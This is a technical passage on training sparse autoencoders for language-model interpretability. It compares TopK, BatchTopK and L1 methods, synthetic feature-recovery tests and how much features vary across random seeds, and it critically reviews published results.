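4. Compute the residual $r = x - \hat{x}$ and the loss $\mathcal{L} = \lVert r \rVert^2$, with no other term.
5. Update the parameters. For each latent in the top $K$, the gradients are

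$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial u_m} = -2 z_m r, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_m} = -2\,(r \cdot u_m)\,\bar{x} .$$

For every other latent they are zero.

Training moves against the gradient, so the first formula turns the decoder direction towards the part of the input not yet reconstructed. The second raises the latent's pre-activation on similar inputs if more of its direction would improve the reconstruction, and lowers it otherwise. The choice of latents in step 2 has no gradient, so the latent ranked $K+1$ is not trained on that input, even if it would have reconstructed the input better than the latent ranked $K$.

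### Why the activations do not shrink

Sparsity comes from step 2, so the loss doesn't need a penalty. With one latent and a feature of strength $x$, training minimises $\tfrac12(x-z)^2$, which is smallest at $z = x$ instead of $x - \lambda$. Each activation uses one of the $K$ places, whether it is strong or weak.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) checked this on language-model activations in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, using the previous section's test, which refits the activations of a fixed set of latents. Refitting raised the activations of L1 SAEs on average, as in the toy model, while those of TopK SAEs showed no such bias. Correcting the L1 activations closed only part of the gap in reconstruction quality between L1 and TopK SAEs, so shrinkage can't be the only reason TopK reconstructs better.

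TopK doesn't remove every cause of wrong activations. Interference between overlapping directions can still distort activations, as in the toy SAE with tied weights. Absorption can also occur without an L1 penalty. *A is for Absorption* (2024) shows this with twelve perpendicular features, one of which appears only when a particular other one is present. The SAE used a variant of TopK that kept an average of two latents active, slightly fewer than the average of 2.14 features per input, and still showed clear absorption between the two nested features.

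### From handwritten digits to GPT-4

TopK selection predates its use on language models. In *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2013) trained autoencoders with tied weights on small images of handwritten digits and toys, using the selection of the $K$ largest units as the only nonlinearity. They derived the method from an older sparse coding algorithm that first estimates which directions are active and then solves for their strengths exactly. Their version replaces the computationally intensive exact solution with a single gradient step.

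They also proved that the selection finds the right directions if

$$K \mu \le \frac{z_{\min}}{2 z_{\max}},$$

where $\mu$ is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions, and $z_{\min}$ and $z_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest true strengths on that input. For 32 equally strong features, $\mu$ can be at most 1/64, or about 0.016. Random directions in 512 dimensions typically overlap by 0.04, so the guarantee doesn't extend to the usual picture of a language model. The selection may still work there, because the proof assumes that all the overlaps add up in the worst possible way.

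The choice of $K$ changed what the units learned. On the digits, with 1,000 hidden units, $K = 100$ gave very local features, while $K = 10$ gave features so global that they no longer split a digit into parts. A simple classifier using the features had its lowest error rate, 1.35%, at $K = 25$, compared with 2.10% at $K = 10$.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI brought the method to large language models, training TopK SAEs on the residual streams of GPT-2 small and models in the GPT-4 family. The largest SAE had 16 million latents and was trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. Substituting its reconstructions into GPT-4 considerably worsened the model's predictions, to about the level of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

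Gao and colleagues mainly wanted to measure how the error depends on the number of latents and on $K$. The formula they fitted for GPT-4 implies that an SAE with 131,072 latents and $K = 32$ leaves about 42% of the variance unexplained. Using eight times as many latents would reduce this to 36%, and raising $K$ to 128 instead would reduce it to 34%. The formula also implies that about 20% would remain unexplained at $K = 32$ however many latents the SAE had.

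A larger $K$ lowers reconstruction error but isn't necessarily better overall. When Gao and colleagues used single latents to predict the answers to 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, the scores first rose with $K$ and then fell. Simple explanations based on token patterns also fitted the latents less well as $K$ increased. At a given sparsity, TopK reconstructed activations better than L1 SAEs and about as well as gated ones. But Gao and colleagues considered many of the latents, especially those for GPT-4, not yet monosemantic enough.

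### The auxiliary loss for dead latents

A latent that never reaches the top $K$ never receives a gradient. In Gao and colleagues' tests, up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. Their largest SAE had only 7% dead latents, but that was still more than a million.

Two changes made most of the difference. One was to start each encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction. The other was an auxiliary loss, usually called AuxK, that trains dead latents on whatever the live ones leave unexplained:

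$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert^2, \qquad e = x - \hat{x} .$$

Here $\hat{e}$ is a reconstruction of the error $e$ from the 512 dead latents with the largest pre-activations, and $\alpha$ is typically 1/32. A latent counts as dead after 10 million tokens without activating. The extra term increases training compute by only about 10%.

Makhzani and Frey had solved the same problem differently. They started with $K = 100$ so that all the units could learn, then lowered $K$ steadily to 15 over the first half of training.

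Later work also found that dead latents are mainly a problem at small $K$. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), they appeared only at $K = 16$, the smallest value tested, and all had recovered by the end of training. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) found that even with the auxiliary loss, SAEs with a lower $K$ took much longer to revive their dead latents, and some never revived them all.

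### Two latents compete for the last place

Suppose an SAE has six latents and $K = 2$, and one input gives the pre-activations

$$1.20, \quad 0.51, \quad 0.50, \quad 0.10, \quad -0.20, \quad -0.60 .$$

The SAE keeps latents 1 and 2, and latent 3 misses the last place by 0.01.

For example, suppose the input contains two perpendicular features, one of strength 1.2 that latent 1 already represents exactly, and one of strength 1 that no latent represents yet. Latents 2 and 3 are perpendicular to the first feature and have cosine similarities of 0.51 and 0.50 with the second. The encoder and decoder weights are tied, latent 1 is held fixed, the learning rate is 0.1, and directions are rescaled to length one after each step. The first update raises latent 2's pre-activation on this input from 0.51 to 0.58. After ten updates on the same input it is 0.98, while latent 3's is still 0.50.

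With a different random seed, latent 3 might have started slightly ahead and learned the feature instead. That would only change the numbering of the latents in the dictionary, unless the two latents would have ended up with different directions.

The earlier example of code and Python shows how this could happen. If $K$ is at least 2, the true dictionary and the absorbed one, which has the diagonal in place of the Python direction, reconstruct every text equally well, so the squared error does not favor either. Early in training, a latent near the Python direction or one near the diagonal might narrowly make the top $K$. That could decide which dictionary the SAE learns, and later training would not necessarily reverse it.

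In an L1-trained SAE with a ReLU, all four latents with positive pre-activations stay active on the six-latent input. Latents 2 and 3 both receive gradients, and their decoder gradients differ in size by only 2% because they are proportional to the activations. The L1 penalty is also lower for the absorbed dictionary, so L1 training would tend to favour that one whatever the seed. Chance still plays a part, because the penalty can push a weak latent to zero, where it also stops learning.

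### How well competition explains seed dependence

This mechanism is plausible but not proven. Makhzani and Frey described part of it in 2013 to explain dead units. They said that when $K$ is small, the network assigns units to groups of inputs early on, keeps reinforcing those units and leaves the others unadjusted. They did not compare random seeds.

The worked example also exaggerates the effect by repeating one input. In practice, the second feature would appear alongside many different features, each of which would shift the two pre-activations slightly. An accompanying feature of strength 1.2 in a random direction in 512 dimensions typically shifts each by about 0.05, much more than the lead of 0.01. Latent 3 would then be selected on roughly 45% of inputs and be trained almost as much as latent 2. An early lead can become permanent only if it grows larger than this noise before the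 other latent catches up.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs trained with different seeds had fewer latents in common as $K$ increased. This is harder to reconcile with the mechanism, because a larger $K$ lets more latents learn from each input, so one would expect the outcome to depend less on chance. They also found that longer training made the SAEs more alike, which one would not expect if early accidents were permanent.

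Competition could still play a part. A larger $K$ also selects more weak latents, whose pre-activations may be nearly tied, and allows more combinations of directions to reconstruct the same input. These effects could outweigh the benefit of training more latents, but this explanation was made to fit the result. Paulo and Belrose give a more general explanation, that the loss has many local optima and the seed determines which one training reaches. Competition for the last of the $K$ places would be only one way for training runs to reach different optima.

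*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival explanation. It finds that the directions that change from seed to seed tend to lie in a smaller subspace that changes little. The SAEs seem to find the same region of activation space and divide it up differently. Competition might still determine how each SAE divides the region. But the finding suggests that the underlying cause is that several divisions work about equally well. If so, giving the losing latents more gradient wouldn't necessarily make SAEs trained from different seeds learn the same directions.

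A direct test would be to record which latents narrowly miss the top $K$ early in training, force some of them into the top $K$, and check whether the final dictionary changes.

### When inputs need different numbers of latents

A fixed $K$ sets the same limit on active latents for every token, however many features the token has. If $K$ is 32, a token with five features can get up to 27 unnecessary latents, while a token with 60 features will have at least 28 of those features left out. Gao and colleagues called this "likely suboptimal" and suggested limiting the average number of active latents instead.

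BatchTopK, introduced by Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, ranks all the activations in a batch together. For a batch of $n$ inputs, it keeps the $n \times K$ largest, whichever inputs they come from. The rest of the training step, including the auxiliary loss, is the same as in TopK.

Suppose $K = 2$ and a batch contains two inputs. This time the latents have perpendicular directions, so each activation equals the strength of a separate feature:

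| | Activations | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 1.20, 0.51, 0.50, 0.10 | 1.20, 0.51 | 1.20, 0.51, 0.50 |
| Second input | 0.90, 0.05, 0.02 | 0.90, 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Total squared error | | 0.260 | 0.013 |

Both methods use four active latents in total, but BatchTopK allows one more for the first input and one fewer for the second, where the extra latent contributed almost nothing. *Priors in Time* (2025) describes the difference in terms of Lagrange multipliers, which can be thought of as the penalty for each active latent. TopK has a separate multiplier for each input, while BatchTopK has one for the whole batch. This makes BatchTopK similar to the JumpReLU penalty, except that the researcher chooses the average number of active latents, which then determines the multiplier.

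Ranking across a batch makes a latent's activation on one text depend on which other texts are in the batch. To avoid this, Bussmann and colleagues replace the ranking after training with a fixed threshold, the smallest activation kept in a batch, averaged over many batches. This turns the SAE into a JumpReLU SAE with one threshold for all latents. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK in this form for all its SAEs.

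Bussmann and colleagues tested BatchTopK on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B with $K$ at 16, 32 and 64. The number of active latents per token ranged from one to more than 80. The tokens with very few were mostly the marker that opens each text, which carries little information. BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on both models. It also reconstructed them better than JumpReLU, but on Gemma it preserved the model's predictions better than JumpReLU only at $K = 16$. The comparison with JumpReLU is less exact because those SAEs matched the target sparsity only approximately. Bussmann and colleagues did not test whether people could interpret the latents.

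BatchTopK doesn't remove competition either. In the table, the feature with strength 0.50 now gets a latent, but some other activation in the batch always falls just below the cutoff and is set to zero. Because the ranking compares raw sizes, an input with larger activations gets more latents even if it contains no more features, unless one rescales the inputs first.

### Counting before or after selection

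In the six-latent example, four pre-activations are positive but only two latents are active, so the L0 is 4 before selection and 2 after it. The two counts are the same for L1 and JumpReLU SAEs. They differ for TopK because a latent outside the top $K$ receives no gradient on that input, so nothing pushes its pre-activation below zero.

Counting latents before or after TopK selection can change which method looks better. Chen and colleagues compared TopK with their own method on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model from Alibaba. At equal sparsity, the two methods reconstructed activations about equally well when they counted TopK's latents after selection, but their own method was clearly better when they counted before it. Counting after selection is fairer for comparing reconstruction, because the decoder never receives the discarded values. Chen and colleagues also report that individual TopK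 latents are generally less sparse than their own method's, but that comparison counts all positive pre-activations, including those that selection discards.

The earlier count matters more for using a latent as a detector. A latent with a pre-activation of 0.50 can be active on one input and inactive on another, depending on the other latents' pre-activations, so an inactive latent doesn't show that its feature is absent. When Gao and colleagues tested single latents on classification tasks, they used the values before selection, which avoids this problem.

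The discarded values may be inaccurate, however. Gao and colleagues raised $K$ after training and found that the reconstruction improved slightly at first, then became much worse. They described this as a kind of overfitting to $K$. Their fix, Multi-TopK, adds a second reconstruction loss that uses $4K$ active latents and has an eighth of the weight of the first. The SAE then works over a wide range of $K$, though slightly less well at the original value. In the six-latent example, Multi-TopK would also give latent 3 a gradient, since $4K = 8$ is enough to include all six latents.

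## Tests on data whose true features are known

Nobody has a list of the features that a language model represents, so researchers can't check whether an SAE trained on the model has found the right ones. They can check this on synthetic data. They choose the feature directions, decide which features are active on each input and how strongly, and train an SAE only on the weighted sums of the active directions. They can then compare the learned dictionary with the directions they chose.

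### Sixteen features in eight dimensions

Song and colleagues drew 16 random directions in 8 dimensions and generated 50,000 activations. Each activation was the sum of three randomly chosen features, with strengths drawn from a normal distribution. They trained TopK and L1 SAEs with 16 latents, set $K$ to 3, the true number of active features, and repeated the training with five seeds. The average similarity between the learned and true directions (GT-MCC) was 0.97 for TopK and 0.63 for L1.

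By a rough calculation, two unrelated dictionaries of this size would score about 0.6, so the L1 SAEs learned almost nothing about the true directions.

That is a surprisingly bad result for a method that had found the true directions in Conjecture's toy experiments, and the set-up may partly explain it. Strengths drawn from a normal distribution are negative half the time, and a ReLU SAE needs two latents for a feature that takes both signs, so 16 latents are too few for 16 features. In their theoretical analysis, Song and colleagues use a TopK encoder that keeps the sign of each activation, while their L1 SAE has a ReLU. If the experiment used the same two encoders, much of the gap could come from how the encoders treat signs rather than from how each method enforces sparsity.

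TopK also had an advantage because $K$ was set to the true number of active features. To test how much this matters, Song and colleagues generated data with 40 features, 8 of them active at a time, and varied $K$ from 2 to 16. Recovery was best at $K = 8$ and fell sharply below that value but gradually above it. They therefore recommend setting $K$ about 20–50% too high when in doubt. But the data had only 8 dimensions. Any 8 independent directions can reconstruct every point in such a space, so a limit of 8 active latents barely constrains the reconstruction, and the exact shape of the curve may not hold in less crowded settings.

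### Selection ambiguity

In practice nobody knows the number of features either, so an SAE will usually have too many latents or too few. Song and colleagues tested both cases with TopK, again with 8 active features per input. They measured similarity to the truth and, with the same formula, similarity between runs (the PW-MCC):

| True features | Latents | Similarity to the truth | Similarity between runs |
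|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

With twice as many latents as features, the SAEs found nearly all the true directions, but their latents matched much less closely from run to run. Song and colleagues attribute this to "selection ambiguity", in which several latents settle near the same feature and the best-fitting one varies between runs. In a similar test with 40 features and 160 latents, well over 40 latents closely matched a true feature, so many of the surplus latents were near copies of the useful ones.

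Small errors add to the disagreement between latents. If two latents each have a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the same feature but deviate from it in unrelated directions, their similarity with each other is only about 0.90.

Part of the gap arises because the comparison with the truth counts only the 80 latents that best match a feature, while the comparison between runs counts all 160. If 80 latents scored 0.93 between runs and the other 80 scored 0.61, the average would be 0.77. A low score between runs can therefore mean either that an SAE missed many features or that it found them all and filled its remaining latents arbitrarily. On a language model, the score alone can't distinguish these cases.

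Both similarities were low when the SAEs had a tenth as many latents as features. A closely related test in 20 dimensions gave 0.74 and 0.62, while random directions would give roughly 0.67 and 0.52. The SAEs therefore learned something, but a typical latent probably combined several features.

Runs can also agree more with each other without recovering the true features any better. Song and colleagues divided the 800 features into groups and drew each input's features from a single group. As they increased the number of groups from 1 to 100, similarity between runs rose from 0.62 to 0.67, while similarity to the true features stayed at about 0.74.

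### Rare features

The features in these tests were equally common, but in language a few things are very common and most are rare. Song and colleagues imitated this with ten groups of 80 features. In one version, the second group was half as common as the first, the third was a third as common, and so on. They then counted how many of a TopK SAE's 80 latents matched features from each group. The number $D_i$ for a group with frequency $p_i$ roughly followed

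$$D_i \propto p_i^{\beta},$$

with $\beta \approx 1.34$ in this version and between 1.26 and 1.46 across all versions. The most common group was ten times as common as the rarest, but by this formula it gets 22 times as many latents, about 36 against fewer than two. The SAE also recovered features from common groups more accurately.

Training on squared error favours common features, because failing to represent a feature adds more to the total error the more often that feature appears. An SAE with too few latents will therefore mostly miss rare features, which may be the ones a researcher is looking for.

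Rarity affects agreement between runs too. In a larger test with 400,000 features in 50,000 groups, latents that were active more often were more similar across runs. This relationship was weak with 80 latents and strong with 10,000. However, the training set had only 100,000 examples, an average of two per group. The rarest groups probably never appeared, so their features could not be learned from this data with any method or seed.

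### L1 and TopK on a trained toy network

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, a July 2026 audit by the independent researcher Mohamed Abdessalem Bal, uses activations from a small trained network, the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, with 32 features and 8 hidden dimensions. Each feature was absent from 95% of inputs. The network dropped the 10 least important features and represented the other 22. Bal trained SAEs with 128 latents on the activations, using three seeds per setting, and counted a feature as recovered if some latent had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it.

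| Method | L0 | Squared error | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |
| L1 | 7.9 | 0.0052 | 27% |
| L1 | 10.7 | 0.0033 | 23% |
| L1 | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 15% |
| TopK | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| TopK | 6.0 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| TopK | 9.0 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| TopK | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 11% |

With about four active latents, TopK recovered every represented feature in all three runs, while L1 recovered about 17 of the 22 on average. With nine or more, the two methods recovered similar shares, although TopK had a much lower error. So recovery depended more on the number of active latents than on the method. TopK with $K = 13$ had the lowest error in the table but recovered the smallest share of features, 11%. That is roughly the share that 128 random directions in 8 dimensions would match closely enough by chance.

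A likely reason for this decline is that all these SAEs had more active latents than they needed. If each of 22 features is present on 5% of inputs, the average input contains 1.1 of them. $K = 4$ is already almost four times that number, and $K = 13$ exceeds the number of dimensions, so it hardly restricts the dictionary. Bal didn't test $K = 1$ or $K = 2$, so it's unclear whether too small a $K$ would also hurt recovery.

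Bal's refitting test, described earlier, hardly changed the average TopK activation but reduced TopK's squared error by 65%. TopK's activations were therefore often wrong, though not systematically too low.

A second run casts doubt on the steep decline in the table. Bal retrained the TopK SAEs with $K = 4$ and $K = 13$ using a fully deterministic procedure and a single seed. The $K = 4$ SAE again recovered all 22 features, but the $K = 13$ SAE recovered 18 (82%), compared with 11% before. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* presents the rerun as confirming its qualitative findings. But the three original seeds varied by only about 6 percentage points, so chance differences between seeds are unlikely to explain the increase.

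### Latents that match a feature but never respond to it

A latent can have the right decoder direction and still fail to detect its feature, because the encoder determines when the latent is active. Bal tested for this by giving the toy network one feature at a time, setting the matching latent to zero, and dividing the drop in that feature's output by the average change in the other outputs. For the original SAE with $K = 4$, the median ratio was 169, so most latents affected their own feature and almost nothing else. For $K = 13$, the median was zero, because 17 of the 22 matched latents were never active when their feature was present.

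According to the abstract of *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, up to 77% of the features that passed the 0.90 threshold had no causal effect in this sense. That figure is misleading because it comes from 17 of 22 features, a count that includes every feature's best match, and most of these matches were below the threshold. In the rerun, the latent never responded for 3 of the 18 features recovered with $K = 13$ and 2 of the 22 recovered with $K = 4$.

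The two failures at $K = 4$ had cosine similarities above 0.999. They occurred because the toy network stored some features in opposite directions, and the SAE learned a single latent for each such pair. That latent activates for only one feature of the pair, but *absolute* cosine similarity counts it as a match for both. A signed measure would probably have counted 20 features as recovered by this SAE instead of 22.

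Bal could still bring back the missing feature by forcing the shared latent to a negative value, with little effect on the other outputs. This confirms that the direction is right, but an ordinary SAE never produces negative activations, so the latent still cannot be used to detect that feature.

Bal also tried the method on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 hand-written concepts. Only seven had a latent with a similarity of at least 0.5, and one of those latents never responded to its concept. Seven latents are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the toy results come from only 22 features.

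### Too few active latents mix correlated features

The toy SAEs above probably had too many active latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that having too few is worse. They started with five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, each active on 40% of inputs, so an average of two were active at once. One of the features tended to occur with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an average of two active latents learned all five directions exactly.

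Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then reduced the average to 1.8 and started training from the correct dictionary, so that a bad starting point couldn't explain any errors. The latents for the other four features moved towards the fifth. When they made the correlations negative instead, those latents moved away from it. Negative correlations are very common in language, since most topics have little to do with each other. A latent for French poetry could therefore pick up a meaningless negative component of the Harry Potter feature.

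Training moves latents towards the wrong directions for much the same reason that a narrow SAE mixes features. In a simplified example, an SAE without biases may use only one latent per input, and feature 2 is present on a fifth of the inputs that contain feature 1. The features are perpendicular and have strength 1. If latent 1 points along feature 1, the SAE misses feature 2 whenever both are present, and the average squared error on feature 1's inputs is 0.20. Tilting latent 1 by 13 degrees towards feature 2 reduces this to 0.15. The tilt adds a small error when feature 1 occurs alone, but the reduction in error when both features occur outweighs this, because latent 1 then captures part of feature 2.

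In a larger test, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and an average of 11 features active at a time. An SAE with the correct L0 of 11 recovered all of them. At an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures of features, but many were still correct. At an L0 of 5, mixing affected every latent, especially those for common features. Even so, the SAE with an L0 of 5 had a lower squared error (2.73) than the true dictionary at the same sparsity (4.88).

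This undermines the usual way of ranking SAE training methods, which is to compare their reconstructions at equal L0. A method that found the true dictionary would lose this comparison whenever L0 was below the true value. The TopK results in Bal's table show a similar problem at L0 above the true value, where the SAE with the best reconstruction recovered the fewest features.

If L0 is too low early in training, an SAE may not recover when L0 is later corrected. SAEs that started at an L0 of 2 and moved gradually to the correct value of 11 still had many wrong latents at the end, while SAEs that started at 20 learned the correct features. This supports Makhzani and Frey's schedule of starting with a large $K$ and lowering it, although they used it to prevent dead units.

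JumpReLU SAEs followed the same general pattern, but it was easier to give them a suitable L0. Their L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of penalty strengths, without anyone specifying that number.

### Are published SAEs too sparse?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for the right L0 in a language model using a measure that doesn't require the true features. They take the dot product of each centred activation with every decoder direction, and record the value that a fixed number $n$ of latents per input exceed on average. They recommend setting $n$ to about half the number of latents. If each latent represents one feature, most latents should have a dot product near zero with an arbitrary input, so this value should be low. It should be higher if latents mix many features. In the 50-feature test, the value was lowest at the true L0.

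Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In both models, the value rose steeply once L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near that point also did best on a benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks, each limited to a few latents. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, they put the correct L0 at about 200–250. Most of the public SAEs they checked on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents, had an L0 below 100, so they concluded that most commonly used SAEs are too sparse.

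The classification results are decent evidence that a very low L0 makes latents less useful. They are weaker evidence that most published SAEs have this problem, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso examined only three layers of two fairly small models, with one dictionary size, and the right L0 may well be different elsewhere. Above an L0 of 200, their measure was sometimes almost flat, so it is better at detecting an L0 that is too low than at finding the correct one. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to have become cleaner and others more mixed, which suggests that no single L0 suits all of them.

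Other criteria also favour lower values of L0. Song and colleagues tried values of $K$ from 20 to 640 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and found that TopK runs agreed best at $K = 80$. Gao and colleagues found that simple explanations fitted latents less well as $K$ increased. The best L0 may therefore depend partly on what the SAE is for.

### Strengths that cancel

Most of these tests check whether an SAE learns the right feature directions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* also examines whether it recovers the right activations, meaning the strength of each feature. The paper analyses a mathematical model of an SAE with tied weights, no biases and no L1 penalty, trained on features in superposition. It argues that if the features that share dimensions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, the true directions minimise the reconstruction error, but the activations can still be wrong.

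In the earlier example, two opposing features fell from 1.0 and 0.8 to 0.2 and 0, while the third kept its strength of 0.5. The weakest of the three therefore looked like the strongest. In another example, three features 120 degrees apart have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The SAE returns 0.3 for the first and 0 for the other two.

Some of this loss is unavoidable for any method that uses only the activation. The opposing features cancel except for a difference of 0.2, so strengths of 1.0 and 0.8 give the same activation as 0.2 and 0. The three directions in the second example add up to zero, so strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 also give the same activation as 0.4, 0.2 and 0. But the SAE doesn't return 0.4, 0.2 and 0 either, although those strengths would give a perfect reconstruction with only two active latents. This second error comes from the encoder, and a better encoder could avoid it.

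The claim that the true weights are optimal doesn't hold exactly for the three-feature arrangement. Suppose a fifth of the inputs contain two of the features at strength 1 and the rest contain one. Lengthening every weight vector by 3% then reduces the average squared error from 0.050 to 0.047. This changes only the lengths of the vectors, so the argument about interference still holds.

Features cannot cancel each other if at most one is active. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* proves that an SAE can recover the features completely as the probability of each feature being absent approaches 1. This condition is demanding, because with 200 features, each absent from 99% of inputs, about 60% of inputs still contain two or more. The proof also requires that no two directions have a positive cosine similarity, which at most $2d$ directions in $d$ dimensions can satisfy. The paper's synthetic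 test uses 200 features in 20 dimensions, far above that limit of 40. Even so, each latent responded to fewer true features as the features became sparser, as predicted.

The paper concludes that full recovery is mathematically impossible at realistic levels of sparsity. This is too strong for feature directions, since the BatchTopK SAE of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso learned all 50 with an average of 11 features active at once, although those features were perpendicular, which made the task much easier. The conclusion is more convincing for feature strengths, though it still depends partly on using tied weights and no biases.

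### Reweighting the reconstruction error

The remedy that *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* proposes is to give some coordinates of the activation more weight than others in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \gamma_i^2 (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2 .$$

The weighted SAE gives a smaller weight $\gamma_i$ to coordinates in which many features interfere, to reduce their influence on the dictionary. The true amount of interference is unknown, so the synthetic test uses the variance of each coordinate instead, assuming that more monosemantic coordinates vary more. When features were relatively dense, the weighted SAE recovered their strengths more accurately than an unweighted one and reconstructed the activations about equally well.

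The paper also tests reweighting on Pythia-160M, using TopK SAEs with $K = 32$ and automatically generated descriptions of their latents. With the stronger of two weightings, the descriptions' accuracy in predicting a latent's activity rose by an average of 3.8 percentage points across the model's 12 layers, with gains of 0.8 to 6.9 points on individual layers.

The theoretical case for reweighting is weaker than these results. The paper shows that for a fixed dictionary, suitable weights bring the loss closer to the error in the true strengths, but this doesn't imply that minimising the new loss leads to a better dictionary. It is also unclear how the idea applies to the residual stream, where there is little reason to call one coordinate more monosemantic than another. Better descriptions are useful, but they don't show that the latents are closer to the model's own features.

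### How far the results favour TopK

Two of these tests compare L1 and TopK directly, and in both TopK recovers features better when $K$ is suitably small. Neither is conclusive. The L1 SAEs of Song and colleagues may have failed because of negative strengths, and Bal's rerun gave a very different result for one of the two settings it repeated. Knowing the true $K$ is also an advantage that nobody has with a language model. A fairer comparison would select both $K$ and the L1 penalty without using the true features, for example by agreement between runs.

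Both comparisons also left out correlations between individual features, because they chose the active features at random. The L1 penalty should do particular harm when features are correlated, because it rewards merging them, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested only BatchTopK and JumpReLU. Their results show that limiting the number of active latents doesn't prevent mixing either, though not whether it causes more or less mixing than the L1 penalty.

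All these generators also share the SAE's assumptions that there is a definite list of features, that each feature is a direction, and that an activation is exactly their sum. Success on such data is therefore weak evidence that an SAE will work on a language model, which may represent some features as circles or have no definite list of features. Failure is more informative, because if an SAE mixes perpendicular features even when all its assumptions hold, there is little reason to expect it to separate them in a language model.

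Failures can also be artefacts of using few dimensions. Random directions overlap much more in 8 dimensions than in hundreds, so much of the interference in Bal's toy network and in the 16-feature test could be far weaker in a language model. Overlap doesn't explain the mixing that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found, because their features didn't overlap.

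## How much the learned features change with the random seed

In comparisons of SAEs trained on language models with different random seeds, part of the dictionary changes from run to run, but results conflict on whether it changes more with L1 or with TopK.

### Two runs on the same data

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both SAEs and varied only the initial directions. The trained SAEs had just 42% of their latents in common.

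A latent counted as shared if one-to-one matching by encoder direction and by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. The result doesn't depend much on the details of this definition. Average similarity was 0.72 for latents with the same partner in both matchings and 0.33 for those with different partners, so most latents were either clearly shared or clearly not. Allowing several latents to match to one partner hardly changed the proportion that counted as shared.

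On the much larger Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,072 latents shared only 30% of them. Width seems to be part of the reason, because wider SAEs also overlapped less when trained on the same model, Pythia-160M. A larger $K$ also reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. Paulo and Belrose concluded that SAEs seem to diverge with scale instead of converging on one set of features.

They doubt that absorption is the main cause. In a benchmark they cite, absorption gets worse with fewer active latents and with longer training, but both changes made their dictionaries more alike. They also found no absorption in their own SAEs, though researchers had mostly used the test on the residual stream rather than on MLPs.

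Even with nine SAEs trained from different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each new run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. So latents must differ greatly in how often they reappear, and some hardly ever do. The share of unmatched latents also seemed to level off above zero as the number of seeds grew. If it does, each new run will keep adding latents that no earlier run found.

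Some of these unmatched latents are easy to interpret. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each latent, then tested how well the description distinguished texts that activated the latent from texts that didn't. Latents that appeared in more runs scored higher on average, but many that appeared in only one run also scored well. One such latent responds to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865, compared with an average of 0.72. Its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 to it and a vague description about characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose picked this pair for its contrast, so it isn't typical, but it suggests that a single SAE misses some interpretable features.

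A shared seed can also make dictionaries look more alike. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Another group had matched latents between neighbouring layers in that collection, and Paulo and Belrose think that group's success probably depended on the shared seed.

Paulo and Belrose found that on GPT-2, L1 and gated SAEs shared more latents across random seeds than TopK SAEs did. They plotted this result without giving percentages, but they cite earlier work in which L1 SAEs on GPT-2 shared over 90% of their latents. Those SAEs were narrower, which should also increase the overlap.

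### Ninety-six runs

Gerasimov and colleagues measured reproducibility for each latent separately. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents and $K = 64$ on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7. Each SAE saw one billion tokens, again in the same order. For latent $i$ of one SAE, with decoder direction $u_i$, they calculated the share of the other 95 SAEs that contain a similar direction:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95} \sum_{k=1}^{95} \Big[ \max_j \cos\big(u_i, u_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7 \Big],$$

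where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. They call a latent unstable if it reappears in at most 5% of the other runs (no more than 4 of the 95) and stable if it reappears in at least 95% (91 or more).

The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. That is much higher than 42%, but this definition ignores the encoder, and the model, layer and width also differ. In both studies, some latents were much more reproducible than others. Many GPT-2 latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and relatively few were in between.

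With about 60 active latents per input, the training methods compare as follows:

| Method | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
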